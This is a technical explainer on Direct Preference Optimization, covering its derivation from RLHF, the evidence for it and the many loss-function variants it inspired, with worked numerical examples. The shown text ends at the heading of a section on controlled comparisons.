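# Why so many variants of Direct Preference Optimization were published

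## How DPO turned preference training into a single loss function

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, May 2023) introduced the method. The usual method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate model that scores answers and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function, the quantity that training reduces, which fits in four lines of code. Dozens of papers have since proposed changes to those lines, and most claim an improvement. Whether the field needed so many variants depends partly on what the loss computes and the choices behind it.

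### Supervised fine-tuning, preference pairs and RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny, so practitioners work with its logarithm, which is negative. A response of a hundred tokens might have a log-probability of -80.

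A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers first address this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect example responses and train the model to make them more probable. SFT only teaches the model to imitate, so a person or a stronger model must write good answers for it to learn from. It also provides no signal about what makes one answer worse than another.

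Comparisons supply that signal, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, the preferred one called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. For the prompt "How do I get a coffee stain out of a cotton shirt?", the chosen response might list three steps in order, and the rejected one might ramble about the history of cotton.

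RLHF uses such pairs to train a model in three stages. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler and colleagues, set out the core of the procedure for language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, and for the SFT stage they used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of the desired answer. In the second stage, the contractors ranked several model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. In the third stage, the language model wrote responses to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusted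 the language model to score higher. Contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Two details of this pipeline carry over into DPO. One is the assumption that links rewards to choices, the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It states that the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

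$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is a response, *r* is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its probability is about 0.73. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

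A reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, so a language model that produces very different text can get high scores for bad answers, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. To limit this, RLHF also subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. It measures that distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A setting called beta sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

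The third stage is the most difficult because the language model has to generate new text throughout training and several large networks have to run together. Rafailov and colleagues describe the whole procedure as complex and often unstable.

### The derivation in four steps

The starting point is the objective of the third stage. Among all possible policies π (a policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, is the model under training), RLHF looks for the one that maximises

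$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

which is the average reward minus beta times the distance from the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution, known well before DPO. Divide the objective by beta and flip its sign, so that maximising becomes minimising. What remains is the average of the logarithm of a ratio, with π on top and the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β) underneath. If the lower term summed to one over all responses, it would be a probability distribution and the average would itself be a KL divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The lower term does not sum to one, but dividing it by its own sum, *Z(x)*, repairs that. The best policy is then equal to the repaired term:

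$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The optimal model is the reference model with each response made more or less likely according to its reward. A smaller beta makes the reward's effect stronger. When one response has a reward 0.3 higher than another, a beta of 0.1 multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 20, while a beta of 1 multiplies it by 1.35.

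The formula is of little direct use, because *Z(x)*, the partition function, is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues instead read the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, both responses answer the same prompt, and *Z* depends on the prompt alone. The term that nobody can compute therefore appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The remaining formula gives the probability of a human preference using nothing except the probabilities that two language models assign to two responses. Replace the unknown optimal policy with the model under training,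 ask for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable, and the DPO loss follows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

with *c* for chosen and *r* for rejected, averaged over all the pairs in the dataset. Each of the two terms in the bracket is an implicit reward: beta times the amount by which training has raised or lowered the log-probability of that response. Their difference is the margin.

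Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the rewriting loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and each family of such functions contains exactly one implicit reward. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability. Deriving the loss from preferences also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes how people choose. The equivalence with RLHF holds only at the optimum, for a policy that can represent any distribution over responses. A real network trained for a few passes over a finite dataset meets none of these conditions exactly. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how well DPO works in practice, and researchers could still argue that a different loss would work better.

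### What the gradient does, and one pair worked through

Training changes the model in the direction that the gradient of the loss gives. For DPO that direction raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it multiplies the push by a weight:

$$w = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)$$

where the hats mark implicit rewards. The weight measures how wrong the model still is about the pair. It approaches 1 when the implicit rewards rank the rejected response far above the chosen one, equals 0.5 when they tie, and shrinks towards 0 as the chosen response pulls ahead. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and by a wide margin, thus contribute little. In the original experiments a naive version without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

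In the coffee stain example, the policy might, partway through training, give the chosen response a log-probability of -80 and the rejected one -135, while the reference model gives them -82 and -134. Training has then raised the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected one's by 1. With beta at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and -0.1, and the margin is 0.3. The loss is -log σ(0.3), or about 0.55, and the gradient weight is σ(-0.3), or about 0.43. These are modest drops from the loss of 0.69 and weight of 0.5 that every pair has at the start of training, when the policy and reference model are identical and the margin is 0.

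Rafailov and colleagues print PyTorch code for the loss in their appendix. With plainer variable names and the numbers of the example, its core is this:

```
policy_gap    = policy_chosen - policy_rejected         # -80 + 135 = 55
reference_gap = reference_chosen - reference_rejected   # -82 + 134 = 52
margin        = beta * (policy_gap - reference_gap)     # 0.1 * 3 = 0.3
loss          = -F.logsigmoid(margin)                   # 0.55
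```

All four inputs are log-probabilities that ordinary training software already computes, and the model doesn't generate any text during training. Because the reference model never changes, developers can compute its two log-probabilities for every pair in advance and store them. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that this halves peak memory use.

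Beta affects how far the policy moves from the reference model. At a beta of 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the log-probabilities in the example give a margin of 1.5 and a weight of only 0.18. With a lower beta, the policy has to move further from the reference model before the pair's weight falls that low.

Several properties of the loss are visible in the code, and each later gave researchers a reason to alter it. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. If the policy had assigned log-probabilities of -84 and -139 in the example, both responses would have become less likely than under the reference model, but the margin would still be 0.3 and the loss would be the same. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter model called Olmo in which the log-probability of the chosen response could drift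 down as the margin widened. The loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, however large it already is, so there is no point at which a pair counts as finished. It also treats a pair in which one answer is far better the same as a pair in which the two are almost equally good. How much damage these properties do is an empirical question, and Lambert says the practical effect of the first "is not well known."

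### What the original paper tested

The experiments in the DPO paper covered three tasks, with models of at most 6 billion parameters.

In the most controlled experiment, GPT-2-large continued the openings of IMDb film reviews, aiming for a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could build the preference pairs automatically (six pairs from four completions for each of 25,000 openings) and measure how much reward each method gained for a given distance from the reference model. Over 22 training runs with different settings, DPO earned the highest reward at every distance, beating even a version of PPO that had access to the classifier. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper, because both methods pursue the same objective and the result shows how well each optimises it.

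The second task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person and preferred DPO's in about 61% of cases, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. On news articles, which were not in either model's preference training data, the figures were 36% and 26%. Human raters who saw DPO and PPO summaries side by side chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned conciseness, but 47% when they did not, because it then favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people do.

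The third task was dialogue, using the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia and a dataset of 170,000 conversations from the AI company Anthropic. The comparison with RLHF is weakest here because it relies on a substitute for PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available model trained with PPO on the same data, but found no setting at which it outperformed the base Pythia model. Instead, they sampled 128 responses to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or exceeded this method, and it was the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 preferred to the chosen responses in the dataset.

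The DPO paper reported almost no tuning of beta and suggested that DPO might do better still with more. It left open how DPO behaves on larger models, how it generalises compared with an explicit reward model, and whether it over-optimises its implicit reward. Anyone who worked on DPO in the following year could point to these gaps.

### From May 2023 to the first wave of models

Rafailov and colleagues presented a version of *Direct Preference Optimization* at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning that summer. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, then accepted the paper for its main track and gave it an oral presentation. Lambert notes that SLiC-HF, which also trains on preferences without reinforcement learning, came out slightly earlier than DPO. He attributes its failure to catch on to "a combination of luck and effectiveness".

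Adoption took some months. Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most open models described as aligned had gone through SFT only. DPO looked like a solution, but people lacked the right data and settings for it until about the autumn. The most important setting was the learning rate, the size of each training step, which had to be surprisingly low.

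In *Zephyr* (October 2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The preferences came from UltraFeedback, a new public dataset with 64,000 prompts, four model-written responses to each, and ratings by GPT-4 instead of human annotators. The response with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one. The peak learning rate was 0.0000005, one fortieth of the rate for SFT on the same model, and beta was 0.1.

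Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a small set of two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times as large that Meta had trained with RLHF on human preferences, scored 6.86. Tunstall and colleagues also tested the training stages separately. With SFT alone, the model scored 6.64. More SFT on the best-rated UltraFeedback responses lowered the score to 6.19, whereas DPO on the same dataset raised it to 7.00, so the model learned something from the comparisons that it did not learn by imitating the best responses. DPO without any SFT beforehand gave 4.76, partly because the model never learned the format of a conversation. After one pass over the data, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly, which is usually a sign of overfitting, yet further passes improved its benchmark scores. Tunstall and colleagues warned that GPT-4 as a grader favours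 verbose answers and models trained on its own outputs.

A month later, in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) at the Allen Institute for AI applied Zephyr's settings to Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The resulting family, Tülu 2, showed that DPO could scale to large models, which the original paper had left open. Ivison and colleagues were surprised that the settings carried over unchanged, and they call the low learning rate "required for stable and effective DPO training". The gains showed up mainly where a language model was the judge. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, DPO added 11.2, 10.6 and 8.5 percentage points at the three sizes. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by half a point at most, and the largest model lost almost 18 points on a multilingual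 question-answering test.

Lambert, who co-authored both papers and so is not a neutral source, writes that these models "opened the floodgates" of research on this stage of training. A small group could now build a working baseline at modest cost from a public SFT model, a public dataset and published settings. Much of the work that followed in 2024 focused on the loss itself. Lambert remembers that year's iteration on DPO methods as exciting, and he also thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

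### What an explanation by incentives would require

The two parts of Lambert's view are in tension. If the loss matters little, something other than usefulness must explain why so much work went into it. The obvious candidate is that papers about new losses were easy to write and publish. What would have to be true for publication incentives, rather than scientific need, to explain the number of variants?

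For publishing incentives to explain the number of DPO variants, the variants would have to be very similar, and their reported gains would have to shrink or vanish when someone trains them all on the same data and chooses their settings with equal care. A gain that survives such a comparison is a good enough reason to publish. A new variant would also have to take little work to produce, and most attempts would have to score higher than DPO on the benchmarks. Reviewers would have to value a new method with a higher score above a careful finding that DPO was fine. Developers, who do not need publications in the same way, would have to ignore most of the variants.

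Some of these conditions could hold without anyone being at fault. DPO had identifiable weaknesses, and nobody knew in early 2024 which repair would work, so researchers may reasonably have tried many small changes and discarded most of them. Experiments that need few resources also attract curious people as well as ambitious ones. The case that incentives drove the variants is strongest if they kept appearing after controlled comparisons had shown little difference between them. It is weakest if each variant addressed a documented failure and the better ones were adopted.

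## How many variants there are and what they change

### What the available lists count

The number of DPO variants depends on what counts as one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest list, with about 170 works sorted by the part of DPO they concern: the preference data, how the model learns from that data, the reference model and the penalty for diverging from it, and the properties of the trained model.

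Besides new loss functions, this list includes DPO itself, theoretical analyses, ways of filtering data, and more than two dozen online methods, in which the model being trained writes new responses and a person or another model compares them. Counting only methods that keep a fixed set of preferences and change the loss leaves several dozen entries. The field was so crowded that three different methods in the taxonomy are called CPO, and another three are called SPO.

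Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) also gave their survey the main title *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, and later extended its coverage to September 2025. They list the objectives of about twenty methods alongside DPO's and describe these methods as a selection. Both survey teams include university researchers and staff from the Chinese company Alibaba.

A software library is more selective than a survey, because someone has to write and maintain code for each entry. In August 2026, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the DPO documentation for its training library TRL, listed 15 loss settings. One is the original DPO loss and another is plain SFT. The other 13 come from 11 methods, two of which have two versions each. This count leaves out some of the best-known variants. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which matches papers to functions in the library, shows that KTO, ORPO and CPO have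 separate trainers and that the full SimPO loss is an option in the CPO trainer.

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) compares 33 methods and gives a year for each. Twenty-three are from 2024 and only two are from 2025. One author chose the methods, and they include PPO and four ranking losses from 2005 to 2010, but Lambert also remembers 2024 as the year of iteration on DPO.

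None of these lists sorts its entries by conference or employer, so they don't show how many variants each conference accepted or how the work divides between universities and companies.

### Overfitting and wrong labels: IPO and cDPO

The main variants are easier to compare in a common notation. Let *u* be the amount by which training has changed a response's log-probability relative to the reference model. In the coffee stain example, *u* is +2 for the chosen response and -1 for the rejected one, and the DPO margin becomes

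$$m = \beta\,(u_c - u_r) = 0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$$

The gradient weight σ(-*m*), here 0.43, determines how strongly training pushes the margin up, and it never reaches zero. Most datasets contain each pair once, with one label, so the chosen response always wins in the data. The Bradley-Terry model best fits a response that always wins when the difference in reward is infinite, and the penalty for leaving the reference model then has no effect.

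Azar and colleagues identified this as a cause of overfitting and proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). It replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, which Xiao and colleagues write in this form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The IPO loss reaches zero at a margin of one half. Beyond that, the gradient reverses and reduces the margin. With beta at 0.1, the target corresponds to a difference of 5 between the two values of *u*, and the example pair has reached 3. Its IPO loss is (0.3 - 0.5)², or 0.04, and the push on the margin is 0.40, almost the same as DPO's. The two losses differ more at the start of training, when IPO pushes with a strength of 1 and DPO with 0.5, and at a margin of 1, where DPO still pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.27 but IPO pushes it down with a strength of 1.

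Wrong labels are a related problem. If an annotator clicked on the wrong answer, DPO puts the most weight on exactly that pair, because the model keeps ranking it "incorrectly". Conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes that a share ε of the labels are wrong and mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the reversed one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

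Differentiating this gives a push of σ(-*m*) - ε, which is DPO's push minus a constant. With ε at 0.1, it falls to zero at a margin of about 2.2, so cDPO also gives every pair an end point. (The name is another collision: Xiao and colleagues use it for a method that penalises individual tokens in wrong answers.)

Robust DPO, or rDPO, starts from the same assumption about labels and reaches a different loss. Hugging Face describes it as an unbiased version of the DPO loss for noisy preferences. Unbiased means that the average over randomly flipped labels equals the loss that clean labels would have given:

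$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The push in rDPO is σ(-*m*) + ε/(1 - 2ε), which is DPO's push plus a constant. For the example pair with ε at 0.1, the push is 0.43 in DPO, 0.33 in cDPO and 0.55 in rDPO, so the two repairs for noisy labels change DPO in opposite directions. cDPO limits how confident the model becomes about any one pair, while rDPO pushes harder on every pair and relies on the wrongly labelled ones to cancel the excess on average.

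### Responses without a partner: KTO and APO-Zero

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, which cost more to collect than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) for the second kind of data. The name refers to prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Writing *r̂* for the implicit reward, beta times *u*, the loss is

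$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = -\lambda_c\,\sigma(\hat r_c - z) - \lambda_r\,\sigma(z - \hat r_r)$$

The reference point *z* is beta times the average KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The first term applies to any response marked as good and the second to any response marked as bad, so the good and bad responses don't have to answer the same prompt. Developers can use the weights λ to give losses more importance than gains, or to compensate for a dataset with far more good examples than bad ones.

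KTO also changes how training treats difficult examples. DPO's gradient is largest for the pairs that the model gets most wrong. KTO uses the logistic function without the logarithm, and this function is steepest in the middle and flat at both ends. Its gradient is therefore largest for responses near the reference point and shrinks for those that the model already gets right or gets badly wrong. This helps when the badly wrong examples are mislabelled, but the model also learns little from hard examples that are labelled correctly.

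DPO and IPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between two responses. KTO is a pointwise loss, which scores each response separately. Another pointwise loss is APO-Zero, a version of Anchored Preference Optimization by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{APO\text{-}Zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_c) + \sigma(\hat r_r)$$

APO-Zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, each relative to the reference model. A companion loss, APO-Down, lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more. Hugging Face recommends APO-Zero when the model's answers are worse than the chosen ones in the dataset, and APO-Down when they are better. Having both losses is useful because a strong model gains nothing from imitating weaker text.

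APO-Zero is also equivalent to KTO on paired data when KTO's reference point is 0 and both its weights are 1. Because σ(-*r̂*) equals 1 - σ(*r̂*), the two formulas then differ only by a constant, which has no effect on training. The KTO paper argued from the psychology of gains and losses, whereas the APO paper argued from the relation between the model and its data.

### Memory and length: ORPO and SimPO

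DPO needs a reference model and usually follows a separate SFT stage. Hong and colleagues removed both requirements with Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO). It works with *p*, the geometric mean of the probabilities of a response's tokens, and adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_c - \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} - \log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}\right)$$

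Suppose the chosen response in the coffee stain example is 100 tokens long and the rejected one is 150. The policy's log-probabilities then average -0.80 and -0.90 per token. The SFT term is 0.80, and the preference term is 0.61 before weighting by λ. With λ at 0.1, a setting that Hugging Face takes from the ORPO paper, the total loss is 0.86. More than 90% of that is ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response, which explains why ORPO can skip an earlier SFT stage.

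The lengths of the two responses matter because *u* is a sum over tokens. Raising *u* by 1 takes an average change of 0.01 per token for a response of 100 tokens, but less than 0.007 for one of 150. The margin can therefore move with smaller changes to each token when a response is longer, which is one explanation of why DPO-trained models tend to write long answers. Several variants correct for this. R-DPO subtracts a length-difference penalty from the margin. LD-DPO gives less weight to the tokens of the longer response beyond the length of the shorter one.

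Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), by Meng and colleagues, divides each log-probability by the number of tokens. It also drops the reference model and adds a target margin, γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Hugging Face lists a β of 2.5 and a γ of 1.375 for reproducing the paper. In the example pair, the chosen response's average log-probability per token is 0.10 higher than the rejected one's, which gives a margin of 0.25. Subtracting γ leaves -1.125, and the loss is 1.41. The difference would have to be 0.55 for the margin to reach the target, γ.

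The same pair therefore looks different under the three losses:

| Loss | Settings | Margin | Loss | Upward push on each chosen token | Downward push on each rejected token | Margin at which the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.043 | 0.043 | None |
| IPO | β = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.5 |
| SimPO | β = 2.5, γ = 1.375 | 0.25 | 1.41 | 0.019 | 0.013 | None |

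The loss values are on different scales, so the methods can only be compared by their gradients on individual tokens. In DPO and IPO, the gradient has the same size for every token in both responses. SimPO divides by length so that each token of the longer response gets a smaller gradient. "Target" also means different things in IPO and SimPO. IPO's gradient is zero at the target and reverses beyond it. SimPO's target only shifts the logistic curve, so the gradient there is still half its maximum and continues in the same direction beyond it.

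These choices reflect disagreements about what was wrong with DPO. IPO and cDPO limit the margin, while SimPO is designed to increase it. Some groups removed the reference model to save memory, while Gorbatovski and colleagues' TR-DPO keeps it and updates it during training. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which the original DPO consistently outperformed two versions without a reference model. That result is relevant to SimPO and ORPO because neither uses one.

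### Which defects are established

The best-documented defect is that DPO can make the chosen response less probable. The DPO and IPO losses depend on the same margin, which would not change if both log-probabilities in the example fell by 4. SimPO's loss would rise only from 1.41 to 1.43. ORPO penalizes the fall more directly through its SFT term, which would rise from 0.80 to 0.84.

It also happens in practice. Hugging Face notes that training typically widens the margin by suppressing the rejected response rather than raising the chosen one. Liu and colleagues call the fall in both responses' probabilities likelihood collapse, while Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement. Feng and colleagues found through mathematical analysis that the DPO loss lowers the probability of rejected text faster than it raises that of chosen text. Other researchers trace the problem to entangled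 gradients, where the update that lowers one response's probability also affects the other's.

Since the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, any probability that the two responses lose goes to other responses. The preference data do not cover these, so the loss does nothing to ensure that they are good. Liu and colleagues warn that this can produce undesirable or harmful output. But a fall in probability is not always harmful. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, summarised in the same survey, a higher probability for the training responses was not reliably associated with better performance and was sometimes associated with worse performance.

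The simplest repair is to add an SFT term on the chosen response, an idea that has appeared under more than one name. Hugging Face reproduces the losses of both Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization and Regularized Preference Optimization by combining the DPO and SFT options. The losses differ mainly in the SFT weight, which is 1.0 in the first and 0.005 in the second. The first paper also generates new reasoning examples in repeated rounds, while the second gives a theoretical argument about over-optimisation.

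With one label per pair, no finite margin minimises the DPO loss, so the overfitting that motivated IPO follows from the formula. How much it harms models in practice is less clear. Zephyr's benchmark scores kept rising after it had fitted its training pairs. Zhang and Ranganath, whom Liu and colleagues cite, found that reducing the DPO loss does not necessarily raise the share of comparisons that the model wins, so the loss is a poor guide to whether a model has improved or got worse.

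DPO also generalises less well than a separate reward model, according to work by Lin and colleagues that Xiao and colleagues summarise. DPO's implicit reward matched an explicit reward model on data like the training set, but its accuracy was on average 3% lower across five settings with unfamiliar data. Most of the new losses don't address this problem because they keep the same implicit reward or use the policy's own probabilities as a reward. Online methods address it more directly by collecting preferences on the model's current output.

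A further defect arises because DPO assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Suppose annotators always rank three responses in the order *a*, *b*, *c*. A model with a single adjustable parameter starts by giving them equal probability. Raising the parameter makes *b* the most probable and *c* the least, with *a* halfway between them in log-probability. Suppose also that the dataset contains only comparisons of *a* with *b* and of *b* with *c*, with more than twice as many of the first kind. DPO then lowers the parameter, because this is the only way to put *a* above *b*, and *c* becomes the most probable response. A separate reward model could learn the correct order from the same labels, and RLHF would then raise the parameter, moving probability from *c* to *b*.

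Statisticians call an estimator misspecified when no setting of its parameters can match the truth. Every label in the example is correct, but the outcome still depends on how often each comparison appears. The example shows that this failure is possible, but not how common it is in real language models, which have billions of parameters. Changing the function applied to the margin does not remove the cause, because the model still cannot express the right ranking.

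The variants therefore responded to real weaknesses, but those weaknesses alone cannot explain why there are so many variants. Liu and colleagues describe ten methods that account for whether one answer in a pair is far better than the other or only slightly better. Some require a larger margin for clearer preferences, some adjust beta, and some order or filter the data. Liu and colleagues also describe at least half a dozen methods for noisy labels and still more for length. A defect is enough to explain the first method that repairs it, but a tenth requires either evidence that the earlier nine fell short or some other reason to publish.

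### Testing the claim that many variants are the same

If two variants with different names and derivations were mathematically identical, publishing both would add nothing to the choice of losses. Gaikwad developed an algorithm called Opal to detect such cases. It starts with a score for each response, takes the difference as the margin, and describes each method by the operations that the method performs on that margin. There are three:

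- Add changes the scores of individual responses, for example by subtracting their log-probability under the reference model or a penalty for length.
- Reweight multiplies the margin by a number.
- Link applies a function to the margin, including the final loss function.

DPO scores each response as beta times its log-probability under the policy minus beta times its log-probability under the reference model, then applies the logistic loss to the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores.

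Opal can reduce a method to a standard form if the method meets three conditions. Every Add term must be a difference between two scores, which is true if the margins of *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* sum to zero. Weights may depend on the prompt but not on the particular pair. Every link must be strictly monotone, meaning it always rises or always falls as the margin grows.

Methods that pass have what Gaikwad calls a canonical form:

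$$\mathrm{Add}[\Phi]\;\circ\;\mathrm{Reweight}[s(x)]\;\circ\;\mathrm{Link}[g]$$

Opal obtains this form by merging all the Add terms into one score Φ, all the weights into one weight *s(x)*, and all the links into one function *g*. Adding a constant to every score leaves the margins unchanged, so Opal also subtracts the average score to make the result unique. The program then converts the form into a short code, and methods with the same code count as equivalent.

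For a method that fails, Opal returns a counterexample that anyone can check. One is for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. Suppose response *a* has a reward of 1.0 and *b* has 0.6. If they are the only two in the group, GRPO's normalisation gives them a margin of 2.0. Adding two more responses, with rewards of 0.3 and -0.2, reduces that margin to about 0.9 although neither *a* nor *b* has changed, which cannot happen with a loss that has a canonical form.

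Opal reduced 25 of the 33 methods to 14 canonical forms. The most common form covers ten methods: DPO, SPPO, Nash-MD, INPO, DNO, APO, RSO, XPO, cDPO and rDPO. (APO is listed as an online method, so it is presumably the momentum-based APO, not Anchored Preference Optimization.) SimPO and ORPO share another form. Gaikwad concludes that much of the apparent diversity comes from rephrasing a small set of objectives.

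The result is weaker than it looks, partly because "equivalent" means only that two methods agree on which response is better and on the optimal decision, given unlimited data. Gaikwad says that their gradients can differ in size, that training can lead them to different parameters, and that they can behave differently on finite samples. These differences matter to developers, who train for a limited number of steps on a limited dataset. Also, three of the eight methods that Opal labels "irreducible" (PPO, ReMax and the token-level method RTO) have no single margin between complete responses and, by Gaikwad's account, lie outside Opal's scope.

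The class of ten provides little information about the variants of DPO in particular. Of the nine methods other than DPO, six (SPPO, Nash-MD, INPO, DNO, APO and XPO) are self-play or online methods. Their choice of responses to train on is much of what distinguishes them, but Opal does not examine it. The other three are RSO, cDPO and rDPO, and RSO's main contribution is also a way of sampling responses.

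Some members of the class don't appear to share DPO's loss. In Gaikwad's worked example, the margin of Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) simplifies to DPO's, but Hugging Face, whose implementation approximates the method, describes a loss with a separate target for each response. It pushes the chosen reward towards 1/2 and the rejected reward towards -1/2. In the coffee stain example, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and -0.1, and the squared distances from the two targets add up to 0.25. If both responses lose probability, so that the rewards are -0.2 and -0.5, the sum rises to 0.49. DPO's loss is the same in both cases because the rewards still differ by 0.3. XPO's objective, as Xiao and colleagues give it, is the DPO loss plus a term that encourages the model to explore new responses, and this term doesn't involve a pair.

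Opal's classification also conflicts with its own conditions. IPO's squared loss is not monotone, because it falls until the margin reaches its target and then rises. Opal still marks IPO as meeting the third condition, and describes the loss as encouraging the margin to exceed the target, although the formula penalises any excess. The loss of cDPO, if the table refers to the noisy-label method, also falls and then rises, yet Opal places it in DPO's class. By the stated rules, neither loss should have a canonical form.

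The test for equivalence is also inconsistent. The proof in the appendix requires only that two methods have the same centred scores Φ, while the code that Opal compares also includes the link. IPO differs from DPO only in its link, so it should belong to DPO's class under the proof's criterion but not under Opal's. The figure of ten equivalent methods is not a reliable measure of redundancy.

The variants use far fewer scores than loss functions. DPO, IPO, cDPO and rDPO all score a response by its change in log-probability relative to the reference model. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token. ORPO's preference term uses log-odds computed from the same average, which always rank responses in the same order as SimPO's score. Much of the variety is in how strongly each loss pushes at a given margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses.

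Earlier frameworks had made this point without claiming that the losses were identical. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang et al., 2024) showed that many losses consist of a convex function applied to DPO's margin. The logistic function gives DPO, a squared function gives IPO, and a hinge, which is flat beyond a certain margin, gives the loss of SLiC. Any other convex function that is decreasing at zero gives another loss. f-DPO instead changes the score by replacing the KL divergence in the original objective with other measures of distance, mainly to stop the model from concentrating on a few kinds of answer. Each measure leads to a different function of the same probability ratio.

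According to Gaikwad's summary, a third framework, *RainbowPO*, divides the design of a variant into seven components: the loss function, regularisation, the definition of the margin, length normalisation, the treatment of the reference model, label smoothing and the addition of SFT. Even two options for each component would give 128 possible methods.

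## What happens when variants are trained under the same conditions

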